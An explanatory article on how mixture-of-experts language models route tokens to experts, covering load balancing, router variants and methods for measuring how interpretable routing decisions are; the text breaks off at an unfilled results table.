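# Inspectable routing in mixture-of-experts language models and what it costs in accuracy

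## How a mixture-of-experts layer routes tokens, and how its router is chosen

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, some layers of the neural network contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token, or piece of text. A small component called the router, or gate, chooses which experts to run. Developers use this design because it lets them add parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, without a proportional increase in computation. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

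Jacobs and colleagues proposed a gating network with local experts in 1991, but every expert ran on every input, so adding experts added computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used a sparse version in language models that runs only the few highest-scoring experts. The largest model in one comparison had 4,096 experts with four active at a time, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, defined below) was 24% lower than that of baselines with about the same computation per word.

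Unlike an ordinary network, an MoE model also produces a record of which experts ran for each token at each layer. This record is very easy to collect, but explaining why the router picked those experts is much harder. Some researchers have built routers meant to make the reasons easier to read. The standard linear router is the baseline for all of them, in both readability and prediction accuracy.

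### One token through the layer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In a Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, that vector passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The experts replace the feed-forward part. The vector that reaches them, called the hidden state and written x here, carries information about both the token and its context.

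The router stores one vector per expert, wᵢ for expert i, with as many entries as x. Different papers call this router vector a gate row, an anchor or a centroid. The score for expert i is the dot product of wᵢ and x, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

zᵢ = wᵢ · x

A linear router scores each expert by taking the dot product of the token's hidden state and that expert's router vector. For example, if the hidden state is x = (2, 1) and three experts have router vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, −1), their scores are 2, 1 and 0.

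The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here exp(2) = 7.389, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(0) = 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Top-k routing keeps the k highest. With k = 2 the third expert does not run at all, which is where the saving comes from, and the layer's output is a weighted sum over the two that do:

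y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ its weight. The block then adds y back onto x (a residual connection) and passes the result to the next block.

Papers differ in how they compute the weights. Shazeer and colleagues discard the scores of the unselected experts, then take the softmax over the rest, which gives 7.389/10.107 = 0.731 and 2.718/10.107 = 0.269. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) takes the softmax over all experts and uses those probabilities unchanged, so in this example the weights would stay at 0.665 and 0.245, which sum to less than 1. The difference matters when k = 1, as in Switch Transformers, which send each token to a single expert. Renormalising over that one expert would make its weight 1 whatever its score, so training could not adjust the router through that weight. Keeping the original probability as a multiplier avoids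 this problem.

Prediction error reaches the router only through the mixing weights of the selected experts. Without a balancing loss, the router receives no other gradient (the signal that sets which way each parameter moves), as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) points out. An ordinary training step doesn't run the rejected experts to check whether one of them would have done better. A router vector therefore holds direct evidence only about the tokens its expert received.

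Many models also include one or more shared experts, which run on every token. The router has no part in that.

Routers make up so little of a large model that saving router parameters is not much of a reason to prefer one design over another. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, count 1,048,576 router parameters per layer for 1,024 experts and a hidden state of 1,024 entries. Over eight layers that is about a tenth of their small model, so a smaller router is a real saving at that scale. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 384 experts and a hidden state of 7,168 entries, gives 2.75 million per layer and about 168 million over its 61 layers, roughly one ten-thousandth of the model's parameters.

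### Perplexity, and how to read a gap in it

Most comparisons of routers report perplexity, where lower is better. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If L is the average loss over a test text, perplexity is exp(L). A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well as a uniform guess among ten tokens.

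The same difference in points means different things at different levels, so it helps to convert back to loss:

L(A) − L(B) = ln( perplexity of A / perplexity of B )

At a perplexity of 34, one extra point is ln(35/34) = 0.029 nats, the unit of loss under the natural logarithm. At 9.5, it is ln(10.5/9.5) = 0.100 nats, more than three times as much. Ternovtsii and Bilak use the same conversion when they treat 0.03 nats as about one point near 34. At a perplexity of 9.5, a gap of 0.03 nats is only 0.29 points, which a reader used to the smaller models might dismiss as negligible.

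Fedus and colleagues report negative log perplexity, without taking the exponential. In one comparison their top-1 model reached −1.561 and a top-2 model −1.572, a gap of 0.011 nats, or perplexities of 4.76 and 4.82. Perplexities are comparable only on the same text with the same tokenizer and task. These models were filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one, so their low perplexities do not mean they are better than models that score 9.5.

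### Why routing collapses, and two ways to prevent it

A router trained on prediction loss alone tends to converge on giving large weights to the same few experts, as Shazeer and colleagues observed. They explained that the imbalance grows because an expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster, so training raises its weight and it receives still more tokens. An expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient and stays roughly as it was at the start. This end state is usually called routing collapse, and an expert that receives no tokens, or almost none, is called a dead expert.

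*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) names two costs: rarely used experts learn too little, and busy ones become bottlenecks. The bottleneck is a matter of hardware. Large models spread the experts of a layer over many processors, and the layer cannot finish before the busiest processor does. Fedus and colleagues handled this with a hard limit on how many tokens an expert may take:

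expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert processes at most 125 tokens. If the router sends 200 tokens to the same expert, 75 of them skip the layer and continue unchanged along the residual connection. Fedus and colleagues report that their models typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens this way when the balancing term in the training loss was strong enough.

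That term is the auxiliary balance loss. Shazeer and colleagues had used two separate penalties, one on uneven total weight and one on uneven token counts, and Switch Transformers merged them into a single expression:

auxiliary loss = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave expert i over the batch, and α is a small constant. When tokens and probabilities are spread evenly, every fᵢ and Pᵢ equals 1/N, and N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ equals 1. If every token in the batch instead had the toy scores above and went to its top expert, then f = (1, 0, 0), P = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and the expression would equal 3 × 0.665 = 1.995. Training cannot adjust fᵢ directly because a count has no derivative, so it lowers the sum by reducing Pᵢ where fᵢ is high. This lowers the crowded expert's score on every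 token in the batch. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01.

The load-balancing loss is unrelated to predicting text, so it can steer a token away from an expert that fits it well because that expert is popular. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, call the resulting gradients interference gradients. They trained models with the loss weight α set to 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0, and found no good setting, because small values let routing collapse and large ones noticeably raised perplexity. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, found that the loss also makes the router vectors more alike.

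The set of tokens over which the load is counted also matters. *Function Over Form* (2026) compares several variants. Some developers compute fᵢ separately on each device, some pool it over the whole batch across devices, and some compute the loss separately for each sequence. The per-sequence version is the strictest. If a sequence contains only Python code, this loss pushes the model to spread that code over all the experts, so sending it mainly to an expert that specialises in Python raises the loss. Pooling over the whole batch leaves room for such an expert, provided that other text in the batch goes to the other experts. Anyone looking for experts with a recognisable topic should probably check this setting before examining the router.

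Wang and colleagues proposed a way to balance without the extra loss. Each expert gets a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router selects the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the score after whatever function the model applies to it, but weights their outputs by sᵢ alone. After each batch the training program counts the tokens cᵢ that each expert received and compares them with the average c̄:

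bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

An underloaded expert's bias increases by u, and an overloaded expert's bias decreases by u. No gradient flows through the bias. The update uses the previous batch because adjusting the choice of experts to the current sequence would let information from later tokens affect earlier ones.

The main experiments pass each score through a sigmoid, s = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), instead of a softmax. The toy scores 2, 1 and 0 become 0.881, 0.731 and 0.500, and top-2 routing picks experts 1 and 2. If expert 3 is then short of tokens for 300 batches in a row while the others hold steady, at u = 0.001 its bias reaches 0.3 and its biased score is 0.800, so the router picks experts 1 and 3. Their weights are calculated from the original scores and normalised to add up to 1, which gives 0.881/1.381 = 0.638 and 0.500/1.381 = 0.362. Someone tracing this decision through the trained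 model would have to look up the bias as well as the dot product. The bias is easy to look up, but it reflects traffic during training and has no connection to this token.

Wang and colleagues compared the bias rule with an auxiliary loss (α = 0.001) on a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and one of 3 billion trained on 200 billion. Perplexity in the smaller model was 9.56 with the auxiliary loss and 9.50 with the bias rule. In the larger model it was 7.97 and 7.92, and both differences equal about 0.006 nats. These results are better evidence that the bias rule does no harm than that it helps, because there is only one value per setting and no spread over repeated runs. The bias rule clearly improved balance. Averaged over layers, the busiest expert in the smaller model carried 72% more than its fair share under the auxiliary loss and 4% more under the bias rule.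 In the larger model, the excess fell from 52% to 4%.

Wang and colleagues found that an update rate of u = 0.0001 reacted too slowly early in training, while u = 0.01 made the biases fluctuate late in training. They also tried making the step proportional to the shortfall, and multiplying the score by the bias instead of adding it. Neither improved perplexity, which changed by at most 0.04 points. Later work has changed the update rule itself. Quantile Balancing, for example, computes each bias directly from the distribution of routing margins instead of adjusting it in fixed steps. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) addresses the problem that the quantile must be taken over the whole batch, which no single device holds in a large training run.

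The bias rule can also fail badly. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with 96 experts and one active per token. In the lower layers, after 2,000 training steps, the least-used expert received no tokens, while the busiest received nearly 40 times an even share, or almost half of all tokens. The biases had grown so large that the scores no longer affected which expert was chosen. Routing therefore no longer depended on the token, and examining the router vectors would not explain it. One active expert out of 96 is an extreme setting, and most developers who use the rule now keep a weak auxiliary loss alongside it.

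### Other ways to assign tokens to experts

The sigmoid just mentioned is the smallest change to the linear-softmax router. Softmax probabilities have a fixed total, so raising one lowers the rest, whereas sigmoid scores are independent of one another and don't form a probability distribution over experts. Both functions rise with z, so for the same scores and no bias they select the same experts and differ only in the weights, which in the toy example are 0.731 and 0.269 with a softmax and 0.546 and 0.454 with a sigmoid. When training models of 1 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that softmax routers had higher perplexity than sigmoid routers at similar balance and suffered more from imbalance. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) attributes an advantage of the sigmoid to the lack of competition between scores, because competition under a softmax drives them to grow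 without bound.

A router could also use a more elaborate scoring function. In *Optimizing MoE Routers*, a student project, Harvey, Weale and Yilmaz (2025) built routers from attention and from small multi-layer networks and compared them with a linear router. They judged the linear router fast and the others more expressive. A multi-layer router is somewhat slower, and its scores can no longer be read simply as comparisons between two vectors. They tested latency and expert use on borrowed model parts, which provides little evidence about prediction quality.

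Hash routing uses a fixed function, rather than a learned one, to map each vocabulary entry to its experts. This router needs no training and cannot collapse, and anyone can look up its choices in a table. But it ignores context, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. It also cannot rebalance the load during training, and because some words are far more common than others, a poorly designed table overloads some experts permanently. Ternovtsii and Bilak tried fixed assignments, both hashed and random, in models of about 80 million parameters and measured a modest rise in perplexity.

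BASE layers treat routing as an assignment problem. Every expert has the same number of places, and the goal is to assign the tokens in a batch to those places with the highest total score. Suppose each expert has one place, token A's scores are 2 for expert 1 and 1 for expert 2, and token B's are 1.9 and 0. Assigning A to expert 1 and B to expert 2 gives a total of 2 + 0 = 2, while the reverse gives 1 + 1.9 = 2.9. A therefore goes to expert 2, even though it has the batch's highest score for expert 1. This method guarantees perfect balance but requires extra computation, since *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes BASE as approximately solving an integer program at every training step, using a shortened auction procedure. A token's expert also depends on the other tokens in the batch, so an explanation of the choice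 would have to mention them.

In expert choice, each expert instead picks the tokens with the highest scores for it, up to a fixed number. This again makes the load equal by construction, but one token may get several experts and another none. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the practical reason why neither method displaced top-k routing, which is that a model writes text one token at a time, and choosing over a whole batch fits that poorly. Wang and colleagues add a more serious objection to expert choice. Whether an expert takes a token depends on later tokens, so the choice leaks information about the text the model is supposed to predict. They show that a layer can leak more than K · log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token, where K is the average number of experts per token and R is K divided by the number of experts. For 16 experts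 with two active on average, this is 2 × log₂ 7 = 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15.

They also tested whether models exploit the leak. In a 2-billion-parameter model, they had experts choose from groups of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, which makes leaking easier, and the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. Shuffling tokens between groups removed most of the drop. Perplexity measured under expert choice therefore can't be fairly compared with perplexity measured under ordinary routing.

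DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021, routes text by domain. Each expert is assigned a labelled source, such as legal opinions or biomedical papers, and during training every token in a document goes to the expert for that document's source, so the label explains the routing. When the source is unknown, the model estimates how likely each domain is and mixes the experts accordingly. This method requires labelled data, and the balance of tokens across experts depends on how much text each domain has. It also treats every token in a document the same way, so a line of statistics in a legal opinion goes to the legal expert.

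### What designers choose by

Researchers choose between routers mostly on prediction loss, balance, speed and stability. Fedus and colleagues favored sending each token to one expert, arguing that this reduces router computation, allows smaller expert capacities and simplifies communication. In their comparison table, which is mostly about time, the top-1 model reached a set quality threshold in 62.8 hours and the top-2 model in 80.1, both at a capacity factor of 1.0 and on the same hardware.

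Communication between machines can limit which experts process a token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes node-limited routing, which restricts how many machines a token's experts can be on during training. Under such a rule, a token may not be sent to an expert because of the machine that stores that expert. DeepSeek-V4 dropped the restriction after its engineers redesigned how they divide work among processors.

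Keeping training stable takes considerable effort. Fedus and colleagues found that training diverged when the whole model ran in low precision, and that running only the router in higher precision fixed this. The *DeepSeek-V4* report describes loss spikes that consistently coincided with extreme values in the MoE layers, which routing appeared to make worse. DeepSeek's remedy, Anticipatory Routing, selects experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters while the rest of the computation uses the current ones. It adds about 20% to the running time while active, so the training system switches it on only after a spike and later returns to normal routing. DeepSeek's engineers say they don't have a full theoretical explanation for why it works.

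Many developers also add a router z-loss, a penalty on large scores that keeps them in a safe numerical range but does not balance the load. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sigmoid router that uses a z-loss to keep the scores from saturating, although using sigmoid scores was expected to make the z-loss less necessary.

Readability is rarely one of these reasons. Shazeer and colleagues noted that their experts specialised by syntax and meaning, but only as an observation about the finished model. The closest recent example of designing for readability is probably a penalty on similarity between router vectors, which *Function Over Form* credits to Baidu's ERNIE team. Vectors that point in different directions should be easier to tell apart, but the penalty doesn't require any of them to represent something a person could name.

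### Routers in current open-weight models

Nearly all recent open-weight models score experts with a learned linear router and select the top k; the visible change over the years is in the number of experts. The counts below for DeepSeek-V4 come from its own report, and the others come from Li's survey, a secondary source written with the help of an AI coding assistant. The last column, calculated from these counts, gives the number of different sets of experts that a single layer's router could select for a token.

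| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Possible selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 10.7 million |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 369 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 4.3 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 11 quadrillion |

A person could plausibly read the text routed to each of the 28 possible pairs of experts in a Mixtral layer. The newer models have too many possible combinations for this, so any explanation has to examine experts individually or use the router's scores.

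Several later models follow DeepSeek-V3 in using sigmoid scores, weights normalised over the selected experts, the bias rule, and a small balance loss that discourages extreme imbalance within a sequence. DeepSeek-V4 keeps this design but replaces the sigmoid with the square root of softplus, √ln(1 + exp(z)), which, unlike the sigmoid, can exceed 1. The toy scores become 1.458, 1.146 and 0.833, with top-2 weights of 0.560 and 0.440. The bias moves by 0.001 per step, and the sequence loss has a weight of 0.0001.

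Beam's MoE layer largely follows DeepSeek's but has no shared experts. Its developers add the bias to the raw score instead of to the sigmoid. They give the sequence loss a weight of 0.0005, which they call relatively high, to keep the load even on text unlike the training data. They also shrink the bias steps during training because they think a constant step does harm once routing has settled.

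According to Li, Alibaba's Qwen3 has no shared expert either, and it balances expert load over the global batch. Ahrac and colleagues read router scores from a smaller Qwen3 model and from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In both models, the score is the plain dot product of the hidden state and the router vector.

Both versions of DeepSeek-V4, a current model, use hash routing in their first three MoE layers, where DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary feed-forward networks. The remaining layers, 58 of 61 in the Pro model and 40 of 43 in Flash, use learned selection. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation describes a deterministic table that maps vocabulary tokens to experts in the first three layers. Documentation for software that loads the model, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, adds that only the selection is fixed and that a learned gate still computes the selected experts' weights from the hidden state. So anyone can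 look up which experts a given token will use in these layers without running the model, but how much each expert contributes still depends on context. The passage in the technical report that introduces the change gives no reason for it.

None of these descriptions mentions a cosine router, which scores experts by the angle between the hidden state and each router vector, ignoring their lengths. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* describes a similar router, which uses a sigmoid and normalises the length of each router vector before taking the dot product. The hidden state's length still affects the scores, but it is the same for every expert on a given token, so before the bias is added, this router ranks the experts exactly as a cosine router would.

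## What makes a routing decision explainable, and how that is measured

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can print every score its routers compute. These scores are only a partial answer to the question "why did this token go to this expert?", because people mean at least five different things by that question, and each requires different evidence.

| What the question can mean | Evidence that answers it |
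|---|---|
| Which expert ran? | The record of selected experts |
| How did its score arise? | The hidden state, the router vector and any bias |
| What kind of token does this expert receive? | A description that predicts routing on unseen text |
| What in the earlier layers produced the score? | A breakdown of the hidden state by origin, checked by removing parts of it |
| What difference did the choice make? | A second run of the model with other experts, or without this one |

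Any open model supplies the record of which expert ran. The model's output cannot replace that record, because different routes can produce the same output. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives a simple example in which two routes share all their experts but one. The two experts that differ have equal weights and happen to give the same output for this token, so the next-token probabilities are identical and nobody could tell from them which route the model took. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, suggest that routing can be interpreted even in commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. That would require the operator to publish the routing record.

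A routing decision is inspectable if a person can trace its score to quantities they can look up. An ordinary linear router meets this standard because every number in the calculation is visible, although Ternovtsii and Bilak call linear gates opaque. But the entries of the hidden state and the router vector have no labels, so it is not obvious what the numbers mean.

A decision is explainable if a description in words predicts when the expert will run, which is much more demanding. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace the difficulty to the hidden states. For two tokens with hidden states x and x′, the scores of expert i differ by

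wᵢ · x − wᵢ · x′ = wᵢ · (x − x′)

which is small when x and x′ are close. Tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar scores, and specialisation among experts reflects how the model arranges its hidden states. The converse fails. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compares a hidden state of 7,168 entries with 384 router vectors, so at least 6,784 independent directions have no effect on the scores, and two tokens can differ along them without any change in routing. The abstract of the paper calls similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but its plots for five models support only "sufficient". Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which remains an open problem in ordinary models too.

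### Measures of what an expert receives

Most interpretability measures concern the kind of token an expert receives, and the cheapest ones only count tokens. Mutual information measures how much knowing the token tells you about the expert:

I(T; E) = Σ p(t, e) · log₂ [ p(t, e) / (p(t) · p(e)) ]

p(t, e) is the share of assignments that pair token t with expert e, and p(t) and p(e) are the shares of each alone. Suppose four words are equally common and a layer has two experts. If "the" and "and" always go to expert 1 while "film" and "movie" always go to expert 2, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if "the" and "film" go to expert 1 and the other two words go to expert 2, although that grouping makes no sense. Hash routing would score as high as possible on this measure even with a random table. Researchers usually report a version normalised to lie between 0 and 1. Rare tokens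 inflate both versions, because a token that occurs once looks perfectly predictable. A careful comparison therefore also reports the value for shuffled assignments.

Mutual information with the token also misses the effect of context on routing. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) used pairs of words and texts with human similarity labels to challenge the earlier belief that routing depended mostly on a token's identity and position. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick placed the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context. The two uses activated mostly the same experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, but the overlap shrank in later layers. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) found that the experts that ran while a Qwen model produced its end-of-turn marker differed according to which of ten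 mathematics problems the model had been solving.

Vocabulary entropy describes one expert at a time:

Hᵢ = −Σ p(t | i) · log₂ p(t | i)

where p(t | i) is the share of expert i's tokens that are t. An expert that receives four tokens equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 the maximum is 14.97 bits, so the normalised value is 0.13, while an expert that receives 1,000 tokens equally often scores 0.67. Lower values count as more specialised. But four unrelated words score exactly as well as four words for storms, and an expert for surnames would score badly although two words describe it.

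Comparisons of routers also use three related metrics. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two experts' token distributions are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no token in common. Router entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its probability over experts for a single token, so lower entropy means a more decisive router. Routing coherence measures, for words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, what fraction of the pieces share the same top expert. With 256 experts, chance would give about 0.4%. A router can score well on all of these metrics even if nobody could describe its experts.

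To account for meaning, Ternovtsii and Bilak take the 20 tokens most associated with an expert, convert each to a vector with a separate sentence-embedding model, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. They report two such scores, internal cohesion and external purity, but define them in almost identical terms, so it is hard to tell what the difference between the scores means. A more basic problem is that many experts receive mainly commas, suffixes and word fragments, and an embedding model trained on whole sentences may not produce useful vectors for these.

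They also had three language models rate experts from 1 to 10 for coherence. Each rater saw ten tokens per expert, chosen by pointwise mutual information, log₂ [p(t, i) / (p(t) · p(i))]. This measure ranks a token by how much more often it goes to expert i than chance would predict, so very common words don't fill every list. The raters did not know which model an expert came from. They rated every expert in two models except the dead ones, 2,041 in all. Ratings from repeated rounds had correlations between 0.84 and 0.93.

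The ratings can be used to check the simpler measures. Internal cohesion correlated with them at only −0.05 to −0.14, which is slightly in the wrong direction and explains less than 2% of the variance. Vocabulary entropy did better, at −0.13 to −0.35, but still explains at most 12%. All three raters judged that about half of the experts (44–54%) specialised in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes and function words. This probably explains part of why internal cohesion, an embedding score, did so poorly.

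The ratings also have limits. A list of ten tokens doesn't show their context or the other tokens the expert receives, so an expert can be rated highly for a small, coherent part of its work. The results also depend on the length of the list. When Ternovtsii and Bilak showed 50 tokens per expert for two other training runs, the raters no longer agreed on which router had the more coherent experts, probably because common words diluted the lists.

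### Detection F1 and the share of positives

A description of an expert can be tested by using it to predict routing. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) collect held-out passages for each expert, some with at least one token routed to that expert and others with none. A language model reads the description and a passage with certain tokens highlighted, then judges whether any highlighted token fits the description. The highlights mark the tokens the expert received in positive passages and random tokens in negative ones. The number of highlights follows the same distribution in both, so the model can't use the count to tell them apart. In a small human check, people agreed with the scoring model about as often as with one another.

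The result is an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall R (the share of positive passages found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A description that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision. F1 also depends heavily on the share of test passages that are positive, π. Always answering "yes" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so F1 = 2π / (1 + π), which is 0.67 when half the passages are positive and 0.26 when 15% are. F1 falls with π for useful descriptions too, such as the one in the last column below, which correctly accepts 80% of positives and wrongly accepts 20% of negatives.

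| Share of positives | Always "yes" | A useful description |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.11 |

An F1 score is very hard to interpret without the share of positive passages. Lasy and colleagues use 15 positive and 85 negative passages, close to the 12.5% of tokens that an average expert receives in the two models they study. The last row matches an average expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which runs 6 of 384 experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports scores above 0.8 for most experts, but it uses ten positive and ten negative passages. Lasy and colleagues add that those passages came from an expert's strongest examples and that the scorer accepted a rough fit, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

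Their own test is lenient in one respect. A description never has to distinguish the words routed to an expert from neighbouring words that aren't, because the negative passages contain no tokens routed to that expert. For example, "legal text" could score well as a description of an expert that is sent only some of the words in a contract.

Herbst and colleagues use k-sparse probing, which examines the neurons inside an expert rather than the router's decisions. It tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a concept from only k of those neurons. Good results at k = 1 suggest that single neurons stand for single concepts. The router could still send that expert several unrelated kinds of token, and Lasy and colleagues argue that it usually does.

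### Where a score comes from

A good description of an expert's tokens still leaves open what made the hidden state match its router vector. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference, trace each score back through the model. Because of the residual connections, the vector that arrives at a router is a running total of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MoE layers. Before the router reads the total, the model rescales it with a single factor for the whole token and fixed factors for each entry. Applying the same factors to each part splits the score into a sum:

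score = (part from the embedding) + (parts from attention layers) + (parts from earlier MoE layers)

Suppose the hidden state (2, 1) from the earlier example is the sum of (0.2, 0.6) from the embedding, (0.3, 0.2) from attention and (1.5, 0.2) from an earlier MoE layer. The three router vectors are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, −1).

| Part | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
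| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.207 |
| Attention | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.022 |
| Earlier MoE layer | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.302 |
| Total score | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | |

Expert 2 would come first on the embedding alone, but the earlier MoE layer puts expert 1 ahead. Li and colleagues measure a part's influence by the variance in the last column, because a part that adds the same amount to every expert's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Each part can be split further, down to single attention heads or single experts.

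They applied this to four models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8×7B, using the first 32 tokens of 1,000 or 5,000 web texts. OLMoE is a fully open model with 16 layers, each containing 64 experts, eight of which run per token. In its first two MoE layers, the token's own embedding strongly influenced routing, but this influence faded quickly with depth. After the first few layers, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually mattered more than those of attention layers.

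A few experts influenced routing unusually far from their own layers. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 (counting layers from 0) affected routing through much of the rest of the network, most strongly around layer 6. When Li and colleagues set expert 9's output to zero, the long-range influence of both layers disappeared. Setting expert 14's output to zero left only a weak influence from layer 1. They infer that expert 9 first activates expert 14 and that the two must then act together.

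Variance is an imperfect measure of influence, since a part can spread out the scores of experts that had no chance of selection. Li and colleagues therefore removed the score contributions of each layer-1 expert in turn and counted how many places the top eight experts in later layers moved. The rank correlation between variance and movement was 0.60 for layer 5, 0.71 for layer 10 and 0.58 for layer 15, so variance tracks influence fairly well but not precisely. The parts add up exactly for a given token, but removing one would also change the rescaling factor, so a part's share differs slightly from the effect of removing it. The study used texts of 32 tokens, so it can't show what attention contributes over long documents.

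A routing score can therefore be easy to read even when its cause lies in an earlier layer. Someone may see that a token matched expert 40's router vector in layer 10, know that this expert usually receives dates, and still miss that the match depended on an expert in layer 1. Changing how the router compares the token's hidden state with an expert's router vector would not remove this dependence, because earlier layers would still produce the hidden state.

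### What difference the choice made

Showing that an expert mattered requires changing the route and running the model again. In the toy example, experts 1 and 2 run with weights 0.731 and 0.269. Removing expert 1 and changing nothing else leaves 0.269 · E₂(x). Rescaling the remaining weight to 1 gives E₂(x), and letting the router choose a replacement gives 0.731 · E₂(x) + 0.269 · E₃(x). *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the first method to isolate what an expert contributed on the route the model actually took. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) notes that changing an expert can also change which experts later layers run.

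Selection alone is weak evidence that an expert mattered. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may output a vector close to zero, so they look for examples where the expert adds a large vector to the running total. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four routing statistics, including how often an expert runs and its average weight when it does, predict the effect of removing that expert. At each of 200 token positions, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic and, separately, the one that ranked lowest, then compared the changes in loss. None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model met their criteria. The router's weight for the individual token did predict the effect, but only in the last layer of OLMoE.

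Redundancy explains much of this. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts in six OLMoE layers. In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431. They call a rise of 0.083 nats tolerable, though a rise of that size on every token would increase perplexity by almost 9%.

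Removing any expert may do some harm, so a test that removes experts needs a control. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert that the model had selected for a concept and compared the result with that of removing a matched expert, using 64 prompts per concept. It found no reliable selective drop, possibly because the model compensates. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) removed families of experts whose supposed roles had been fixed in advance, and counted an effect only if it was larger than the effect of removing the same number of random experts. One family, for Arabic, passed, but the other apparent specialisations mostly disappeared under the controls.

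An expert can also affect the model's output and still be a poor choice. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether another route with the same number of experts would have predicted the next token better. They had each model solve mathematics problems and kept the solutions with correct answers. For each token, they took the 32 highest-scoring experts at one layer, added random noise to their scores and selected the top k again. They repeated this 32 times to get alternative routes that used the same amount of compute as the standard one. They then ran the rest of the model on each route and recorded the probability it gave to the next token in the solution.

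They sorted tokens by the average probability across the alternative routes. Tokens above 90% are "confident", those at 50% or below are "fragile", and the rest are "ambiguous". These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
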